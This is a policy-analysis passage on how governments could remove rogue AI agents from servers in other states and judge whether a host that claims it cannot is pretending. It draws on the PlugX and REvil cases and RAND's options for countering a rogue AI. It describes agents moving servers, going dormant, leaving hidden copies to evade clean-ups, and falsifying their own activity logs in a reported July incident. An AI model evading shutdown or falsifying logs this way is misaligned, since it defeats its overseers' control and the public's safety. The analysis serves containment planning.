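With PlugX, officials could delete the program themselves instead of asking owners to do it. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had used PlugX to steal data, and one version spread on USB drives. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over, for $7, an abandoned address that this version contacted for orders. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses were contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could have sent to clean machines around the world.

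Sekoia did not send the removal command on its own authority, because the command would have changed files on other people's computers without their consent, which is a crime in many countries even when meant to help. Instead, it offered each government the data and the means to clean the machines in its own country. Thirty-four countries asked for the data and 22 were interested in a clean-up, but only ten went ahead. Sekoia sent removal commands to about 5,500 addresses in those countries. France began its operation in July 2024 under the Paris prosecutor, with about 3,000 machines to clean.

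In the United States, the FBI obtained nine court warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. A 2016 rule change had made this easier by allowing one judge to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts. Together, the two operations reached perhaps a tenth as many machines as there had been addresses contacting Sekoia each day. That comparison is rough, because computers can share an address or use several. The deletion command also left PlugX on USB drives, from which it could spread again.

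The legal obstacles explain much of the gap between the 34 governments that wanted the data and the ten that acted. A host could truthfully say that it knew which machines were infected and had a tested way to clean them, but no legal authority to use it. But if it had years of warning, it could have passed a law.

### How agents could react

PlugX deleted itself on command, and Conficker did not change its behaviour when people cleaned other machines, but rogue AI agents might respond to a clean-up. An agent that lost contact with other copies could move to a new server, stop the activity that had exposed it, or wait. In the July break-in, agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, although they did so while trying to finish a test, not to hide from a government.

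A slow clean-up would therefore warn the copies it had not yet reached. Nine warrants spread over five months were enough for PlugX, but a host dealing with agents would need to find as many copies as possible in secret and stop them at the same time. If the copies were in ten countries, ten governments would have to keep the secret and act together.

Even a very good operation could leave some copies running. Suppose there are 100 copies and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.6%, and on average five survive. If the survivors doubled every day, there would be more than 100 again within five days. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the authorities would need a success rate of 99.9% per copy. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because the authorities might find every other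 copy through one seized log, or one leak might warn them all.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containing agents from removing them. Containment cuts them off from resources they need, such as computers, network connections or power. But contained agents may leave dormant copies on many devices, and can start again if officials restore the connections before removing these copies. A host that has cut off a data centre may therefore be unable to say when it will be safe to reconnect it. Gruetzemacher adds that not every incident involves agents that resist. For accidental ones, such as when programs compound each other's errors, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange may be enough, and companies could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

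Agents are also harder to hide than PlugX was. The largest open-weight models take up several hundred gigabytes and need specialised chips to run at a useful speed, so they cannot run unnoticed on a neglected office computer. Copying 700 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about an hour and a half, and a provider monitoring its network could notice the traffic. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most sensitive models, partly for this reason. But agents that use an open-weight model need to move only their own small files if the new machine already has a copy of the model or can download one.

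### Attacking the networks instead

If host states could not remove the agents, a powerful coercer might consider doing it itself. Vermeer (2025) examined measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer wrote the study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government.

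| Measure | Damage it would do | Why the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that electromagnetic pulses disable electronics below | Widespread loss of power and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Buildings weaken the pulse |
| Making the largest networks withdraw the routes that carry internet traffic | Disruption to finance, traffic control, public safety and industry | It might set up other routes |
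| Shutting down the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses | Most name lookups would fail after about a day | It could use the numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Severe loss of communications, with some regions cut off | Private links and satellites would remain |
| Releasing AI programs to crowd out or delete the rogue AI | Less damage to infrastructure, but the programs might escape control too | It might defeat them |

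Vermeer estimates that a single nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse's field strength tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid outside failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. He thinks the measure would make sense only against a threat to humanity's existence, and perhaps not even then.

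The website-name servers look easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the main ones are headquartered in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But people depend on website names much more than software does. Cutting physical connections at the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and at important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but there are more than 1,500 exchanges, and traffic could take other routes. The internet measures would only contain the AI, and officials would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

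A government has more power over the internet on its own territory. In January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian authorities made the country's main internet providers withdraw most of their routes within about an hour. The shutdown lasted five days, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost at about $90 million. A host could do the same to cut agents off from foreign targets. But agents inside the country would keep running, and the damage to the economy would make it hard to sustain the shutdown until police had found every copy.

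Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work against an AI that had already spread worldwide. AI programs that hunt the rogue AI seem more promising, but they are speculative, and restrictions meant to control them might leave them too weak to defeat it. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and thinks these would be better wherever officials could identify the target.

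Local measures usually require the host's cooperation, but American commandos killed Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan without the Somali government's help when it could not catch him. The United States might likewise shut down one server in a weak state by raiding the building or hacking the machine. It could not do this in dozens of countries at once, some of them nuclear powers, so a coercing state would depend on hosts more when facing many copies of an agent than when pursuing a single fugitive.

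### Which hosts could stop them

| Host | Agents in a large cloud | Agents on scattered servers | Agents on private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | Very likely, and quickly | Most of those at home, but not copies abroad | Only those it can trace |
| A rich state whose data centres belong to foreign firms | Likely if the firm cooperates, and otherwise only at great cost | Many, but more slowly | Only those it can trace |
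| A weak state with few data centres | Seldom a problem, because few could run there | Some, with foreign help | Few, and none where its police cannot go |

These are judgments, since no government has yet tried. The United States and China are strongest in a *large cloud* because they can give orders to the companies that own the machines. Those companies' records are also the best evidence that no copy remains, because they show how much data an account sent out. If they show a large transfer to a server abroad, the host can truthfully say that it has stopped every copy it controls but cannot stop the one abroad.

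A rich state such as Ireland could probably stop agents in a foreign firm's cloud on the day it asked, as long as the firm agreed there was a problem. The state would have the most difficulty if the firm's own government told the firm not to cooperate. Irish officials could still shut down the data centre, so the state would not strictly be unable to stop the agents, but the harm to other customers might be greater than the harm the agents were doing.

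For *scattered servers*, the PlugX operations suggest that a state with clear legal authority might clean several thousand machines in a few months, but agents that could copy themselves would spread to other machines before then. A host state would do better if it had already authorized one office to order any hosting firm in its territory to disconnect a machine within an hour. Even then, it could promise only that the agents had left its territory, and they might return from abroad.

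Police who have the address of a *private machine* can unplug it, although they may not know whether the owner has a backup. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence, which would let the licence issuer switch off private machines remotely. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against tampering. Chips already in use without it would keep working, and in most countries the licence issuer would be a foreign government or company.

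## Tell inability from pretence when the harboured actor is an AI

No government has yet told another that it cannot shut down rogue AI agents. The closest precedent is the 2021 American demand that Russia act against ransomware gangs, criminals who lock the files on victims' computers and charge to unlock them. The gangs attacked foreign companies from Russia, where American police could not arrest them. But they were people with home addresses, which made them easier for Russia to stop than software that can copy itself.

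### What Russia answered about ransomware

Presidents Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden met in Geneva on 16 June 2021. According to a transcript by Rev (2021), Putin told reporters that the United States had sent Russia ten requests about cyber attacks in 2020 and two in 2021, and that Russia had fully answered them all. He added that Russia had sent 45 requests in 2020 and 35 in 2021 and had received no reply.

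On 9 July Biden telephoned Putin about new attacks. He expected Russia to act even against attacks the state had not sponsored, if the United States gave it enough information about who was responsible (American Presidency Project, 2021). The Kremlin said, according to TASS, that American security agencies had made no inquiries in the past month. A senior American official replied the same day that the United States had relayed "multiple specific requests" through official channels (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Call*, 2021).

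Both statements could be true, because the Kremlin spoke only of security agencies and one month, and the official gave no dates. Outsiders could not tell whether Russia had ignored the requests or never received them. A coercer can avoid this dispute by numbering and dating each request, sending it to a named office, and publishing how many it has sent.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested 14 people whom it accused of working for REvil, a gang that had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the FSB had searched more than two dozen addresses in Moscow, St Petersburg and two other regions. The FSB said American agencies had given it information about the gang's leader, and that it had then identified all the members (Interfax, *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*).

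The arrests are strong evidence that Russia could find and seize ransomware criminals in January 2022, but weaker evidence that it could have done so the previous July. The two presidents had set up a group of experts in June 2021, and the United States had used it to give Russia information about individuals, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022). Russia acted quickly if it received the leader's name only that winter, but waited half a year if it received the name in July.

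The timing suggests politics mattered too. Russia had 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and many experts thought it wanted to reduce tension with Washington, although the American official saw no connection. Russia may also have lost little by giving up REvil, because the United States had already run an operation to disrupt the gang, according to SecurityWeek.

By May 2022 Russia's prosecution of the REvil suspects had stalled. According to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports*, prosecutors could accuse them only of using stolen credit details from two Mexicans living in the United States. Russian officials blamed Washington for not sending more evidence. Oleg Shakirov, an independent expert in Moscow, said that this explanation might look like an excuse but was unsurprising, since the attacks had not targeted Russian organisations. Outsiders could not easily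 test the officials' claim, because the working group that had coordinated the two governments' efforts had not met since Russia invaded Ukraine in February. Interfax (2025) reported that Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council had told a newspaper that the White House had pulled out of the group.

Russian courts eventually convicted eight men. Four received sentences of 4.5 to 6 years in October 2024. The other four received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them for time already served, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

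### What to ask a host that says it cannot

Suppose hospitals in several countries have traced attacks by rogue agents to internet addresses in one host state, and the host says it cannot shut the agents down. The coercer can ask the host six questions.

| Question | What to ask for | An unable host would probably | A pretending host would probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which step of compliance fails? | A written reply about one address, naming the obstacle | Name the obstacle and say what would help | Answer in general terms or keep changing the obstacle |
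| Who controls the machines? | The company's name, and a copy of the order to disconnect them | Produce the order, or explain why it has no power to give one | Claim to have no power over a company that it licenses or owns |
| How fast has it removed other unwanted software? | Dates and numbers from earlier clean-ups | Have a slow record in most cases | Have been fast when the software harmed it |
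| Will it accept a technical team or a removal tool? | Consent to any one of several kinds of help | Accept the least intrusive kind | Refuse every kind, or use the help elsewhere |
| Will it share logs and power data? | Connection records for one address, and a building's meter readings | Send incomplete records early | Send a tidy summary late |
| What can foreign cloud and network firms confirm? | Permission for the firms to answer | Give permission, and the firms' findings would fit its account | Forbid the firms to answer |

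These are tendencies, and an honest host can fail any of the tests. Its *obstacle* may change, for example, as it moves from one step to the next. A ministry that could not find a server in March may find it in April and then learn that it has no legal power to disconnect it. A host that says it has found the agents and later says it cannot find them deserves more suspicion, although the agents may really have moved. If they have, the host should be able to produce the old machine and any logs left on it.

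The coercer can partly work out for itself *who controls the machines*, because public registries list the organisation that holds each internet address. But a data centre may rent machines to a hosting firm, which rents them to a reseller, which rents them to a customer using a false name. An honest host might need days to follow this chain, while a pretending host could stop at the first company and say it had asked. The dates of the host's orders to these companies are better evidence of whether it is pretending than the list of companies is.

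Slowness is normal in *past clean-ups*. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, removing 90% of infections takes about five years. In the slower countries, infections fell by 23% a year, and the same reduction would take nearly nine years. A host that needed six months to clear agents from thousands of hijacked machines would therefore be much faster than most, though agents attacking hospitals ought to get more attention than Conficker, which was doing little harm by then. The coercer can learn more from one quick success than from several slow ones. If the host once took a banned gambling site off a local company's servers within a day, it has the legal power and the contacts to disconnect a server.

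The coercer also has to check that a past success was real. Conficker infections in China seemed to fall sharply near the end of 2010, but Asghari and colleagues found clues that many machines had moved to a newer type of internet address the researchers could not observe. Someone who credited Beijing with a huge clean-up would have overestimated its ability, and might later have mistaken an honest failure for a refusal.

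A host's refusal of *a team or a tool* is weak evidence of pretence if the help is intrusive. The Record reported that 34 governments asked for data on PlugX, malware found in more than 170 countries, but 24 of them (about 71%) did not use the removal command. Their reasons were presumably innocent, since few can have wanted to protect a program that was spying on people in their own countries. Even if every pretending host refused such a tool, a refusal would multiply the odds of pretence by only about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.71). The factor might be higher in an emergency, when honest governments would have more reason to accept.

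President Saleh refused American advisers in Yemen but accepted bombers that Yemenis would not see, so a coercer should offer help in several forms. It could first offer visiting engineers, then a removal tool that the host's officials would run, and then a list of addresses to disconnect. Fear of inspection would not be a reason to refuse the list.

A host can also accept a removal tool and still be pretending. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes a website that Sekoia built in a week so that governments could remove PlugX themselves. Officials logged in and chose which networks to clean, and the system recorded each removal command, 59,475 in all. A pretending host could use a similar website to clean thousands of unimportant machines and leave out the network where the agents were running. The coercer should therefore check which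 networks the host skipped.

*Logs* are most useful if the coercer can compare them with records that the host has not seen. The hospitals' own logs record the time and source of each attack. The coercer could give the host half of these entries and ask for every connection that the suspect machine made that day. Complete, accurate logs would also contain the attacks in the other half, but a forger would not know to include them. Gaps do not prove that the host is lying, because a small hosting firm may not keep records for long, and the agents can falsify logs.

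*Power data* can support a host's claim that it has switched the agents off. If the agents ran on ten large AI servers in a small building, the building's consumption should fall by about 140 kilowatts. That drop would show that some machines had stopped, but not which ones. In a large cloud data centre, it would be too small to notice.

*Foreign firms* can check a host's claims without its help. The coercer should ask them before it sends the demand, when nobody in the host government knows to warn the agents' protectors. A cloud company knows whether an account is still active, and the network companies that carry traffic across the border may be able to see whether the attacks have stopped. But the agents may still be running even if the attacks have stopped, because the host may have only blocked their foreign connections, or they may have moved. After the arrests of January 2022, the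 FSB announced that REvil "has ceased to exist", according to *Russia arrests, dismantles REvil hacking group at US request*. SecurityWeek reports that new malware samples later suggested that the gang might be returning. The firms can be wrong too, as OpenAI was at first about the agents inside Hugging Face.

### Why a host might protect the agents

The Taliban said that Afghan custom and religion obliged them to shelter bin Laden. A government is unlikely to feel obliged to shelter software, but it might profit from leaving rogue agents alone. Agents that steal or earn money could pay local companies for computing, and some of that money might reach officials as taxes or bribes.

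Ransomware gangs in Russia appear to have bought or earned protection in similar ways. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, examines leaked chats among members of Conti, a gang closely linked to Trickbot. One senior member implied that he either informed for Russia's foreign intelligence service or paid it to avoid arrest. Conti also reportedly attacked Bellingcat, an investigative group that has embarrassed Moscow, on behalf of the FSB. The criminals may have exaggerated their connections. Still, a government could find AI agents that attack its rivals just as useful, and if it helped them, it would be a sponsor.

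Russia's choice of whom to arrest is better evidence than the chats. In September 2024 American and European authorities moved against Cryptex and other services that laundered money for criminals. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. In May 2025 Germany named four more wanted members of Conti and Trickbot, and by that autumn Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them. A money-laundering business may be easier to raid than a careful hacker, but Russia already had the four men's names.

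A coercer can make the same comparison with agents. If a host removes agents from its own banks' networks within days but says that it cannot stop similar agents from attacking a neighbour, it probably lacks the will. If the agents do not attack the host's own networks, the coercer should also ask why. Agents that nobody controls have no obvious reason to avoid those networks, so somebody may be directing them, though there are innocent explanations, such as a lack of valuable targets in the host country.

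A host might also protect the agents as a side effect of hiding how it found them. Its intelligence service may know where they are only because it secretly monitors a foreign company's data centre. Admitting that it had located them might reveal the monitoring, so the host could say it had not found them even if it wanted them gone.

An honest host has similar reasons to refuse inspection. Foreign engineers searching a data centre for agents might see the host's own intelligence servers or find weaknesses that their government could exploit later. Privacy laws may also protect the data centre's other customers. Deeks expects states to be reluctant to disclose information about their networks and technology even when they have no connection with the attackers. She suggests that a host may willingly stop an attack if the victim does not ask how. The coercer should therefore ask for a result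 it can check from outside, such as an end to traffic from certain addresses, before asking to watch the work.

### An imagined case with numbers

Suppose the coercer starts with a 25% chance that the host is pretending. That figure and all the percentages in this case are assumptions.

The coercer then sees three signs. The host refuses a visit by foreign engineers, which 80% of pretending hosts and 40% of unable ones would do. It withholds the data centre's logs, which 75% of pretending hosts and 25% of unable ones would do. Last year it took a gambling site off the same company's servers within a day, which 60% of pretending hosts and 30% of unable ones would have done. A host that could remove a gambling site may still be unable to remove an AI, because the site does not copy itself elsewhere when it is disconnected, as an AI can.

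The coercer can combine the signs by imagining 800 hosts, 200 of them pretending, and counting how many fit each new sign as well as the earlier ones.

| What the coercer knows | Pretending hosts that fit | Unable hosts that fit | Chance of pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| The host refused the engineers | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| It also withheld the logs | 120 | 60 | 67% |
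| It also removed the gambling site quickly | 72 | 18 | 80% |

That is enough for a coercer that needs to be 75% sure, as in the earlier example, but not for one that faces the threshold of about 94% in Bapat and his colleagues' sanctions game.

But the host may have refused the engineers and withheld the logs for the same reason, such as to protect secret military servers in the same building. In the extreme case, every host that withholds the logs also refuses the engineers. Then 150 of the 200 pretending hosts and 150 of the 600 unable ones would do both, which would raise the chance of pretence to only 50%. Adding the evidence of the gambling site leaves 90 pretending hosts and 45 unable ones, so the chance of pretence is 67%, which is too low to justify punishment.

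The coercer could then ask for the records of a single address, with everything about the military servers blacked out. Suppose that 70% of the remaining pretending hosts would refuse this too, but only 20% of the unable ones. A refusal would leave 63 pretending hosts and 9 unable ones, raising the chance of pretence to about 88%. If the host agrees, the chance falls to 43%, and the coercer has records that may help it trace the agents.

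The starting estimate of the chance of pretence matters as much as the signs. If the two refusals overlap completely, the same three signs raise that chance from 10% to 40%, or from 50% to 86%. A coercer should therefore set its starting estimate before it sends the first request, using what it knows about the host's motives, and repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower estimate.

### Channels that could carry a request

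The United States and China, which have the most AI data centres, have begun to set up a way of warning each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that they would hold regular talks on AI. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each statement described the channel in one sentence, without specifying what counts as an incident, which office would answer or how soon.

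In November the channel was still a plan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that it would cover incidents involving each country's models.

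If OpenAI's agents had been attacking a Chinese company in July 2026 and OpenAI had told Washington, a warning from Washington to Beijing would have been useful. Such a warning would help less if the agents used an open-weight model, because the government of the country where it was built might not know about them. For the channel to carry requests to shut agents down as well as warnings, the two governments would have to agree that the host must acknowledge each request, say which step it is stuck on and reply within a fixed time, probably hours.

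The American channel with Russia closed after less than a year, when the two governments fell out over Ukraine. An AI channel could close the same way during a crisis over Taiwan. Khramov said in 2025 that cooperation with Washington could resume under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases. Such treaties can survive a political quarrel, but requests under them go through prosecutors and often take months, and by then agents could have left the machines a request named.

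Other host states are not part of the American-Chinese channel. If the agents were in Ireland or Kuwait, the coercer would have to go through embassies, police forces and national computer emergency teams. It could at least find out in advance which office in each country has the power to disconnect a server, and whether that office can be reached at night.
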